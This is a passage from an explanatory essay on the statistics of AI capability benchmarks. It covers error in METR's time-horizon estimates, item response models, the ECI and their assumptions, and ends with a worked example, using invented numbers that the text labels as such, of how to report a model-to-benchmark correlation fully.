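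Errors that grow with task length are more serious for the trend. Suppose METR's times are right for tasks that take 30 minutes, but tasks that really take 8 hours are recorded as taking 16. Four real doublings would then look like five, and a true doubling time of 150 days would look like 120. Resampling the tasks can't reveal this error, since each task keeps its recorded time. METR has few human times for its longest tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

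A bootstrap also can't include tasks that METR never wrote. The METR author says that the organisation, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models may be able to do within one or two years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from ECI scores instead of measuring them, and the companies' tasks and methods were different, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But no check within METR's own suite would detect a gap of even roughly that size.

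Independent replication would help, but there has been little of it. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks, scoring and methods of analysis, so their agreement can't rule out a common error.

### Item response models

An item response model is an alternative to correlating raw scores. Psychometricians developed such models to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions together. A common version is

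log-odds of success = a × (ability - difficulty)

Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a steepness (*a*). The analyst finds the values that best account for all the successes and failures. Abilities can then be compared even when the models attempted different tasks, if enough tasks or models overlap.

An item response model handles saturation better than raw scores do. If all tasks are equally hard and the discrimination parameter a is 1, the difference in ability between scores of 98 and 99 per cent is about 18 times as large as between 50 and 51 per cent. It also quantifies the uncertainty in high scores. With 100 such tasks, the standard error of ability is 0.20 for an AI system that solves half of them and 0.46 for one that solves 95 per cent.

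The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, estimating a difficulty and a steepness for each. METR's related method sets difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it. As Kwa and colleagues point out, one model's time horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other models performed. The drawback is that the method assigns a high difficulty to long tasks, even those that are easy for AI.

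Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches by letting difficulty vary randomly between families and between tasks around their curve relating difficulty to human time. Their model separately estimates three things that a single R² mixes together: how difficulty changes with task length, how much tasks of equal length differ, and how much repeated attempts vary. It also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach.

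These models rest on strong assumptions:

- One ability accounts for the differences between AI models. This fails if some specialise in mathematics and others in reading.
- Each task is equally difficult for every AI model of the same ability. This fails if some developers trained on the answers.
- Results are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Repeated attempts at one task break this rule, so Nguyen and Fithian added a term for the correlation between them.
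- Success follows the chosen S-shaped curve.

Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of AI models made estimates of difficulty and rankings unstable. Epoch AI reported a trend of "0.6 units a year" on an early version of its ability scale. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so the figure means little until someone ties it to familiar models or tasks.

Item response models do not remove range restriction either. With a standard error of 0.20, estimated abilities have a reliability of 0.96 if true abilities have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the reliability falls to 0.61, and the estimates' correlations with other variables also fall.

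### Rewriting a bare R²

Suppose a company writes that "general capability strongly predicts coding performance (R² = 0.8)". With invented numbers, a short but complete version could read:

> Across 30 models released from 2023 to 2026, scores on our coding test rise by 1.0 percentage point per ECI point (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 1.2). The test is not part of the ECI. We included every model with public results on both measures. Their ECI scores run from 126 to 174, with a standard deviation of 12. Each data point is one model's average over 500 problems, with one attempt at each. The residual standard deviation is 6 points, and a 95 per cent prediction interval for a new model in this range extends about 13 points either way. The slope is 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) after controlling for release date, and 0.9 (0.2 to 1.6) among the ten models with ECI scores above 155. A line fitted to models from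 before 2026 predicted the scores of the six later models with a typical error of 7 points. R² is 0.80 in this sample.

A customer could use this report to choose a model for coding. If two models differ by 20 ECI points, the one with the higher ECI has about a 99 per cent chance of scoring higher on the coding test. If they differ by 2 points, the chance is only 59 per cent, so the customer would do better to test both.
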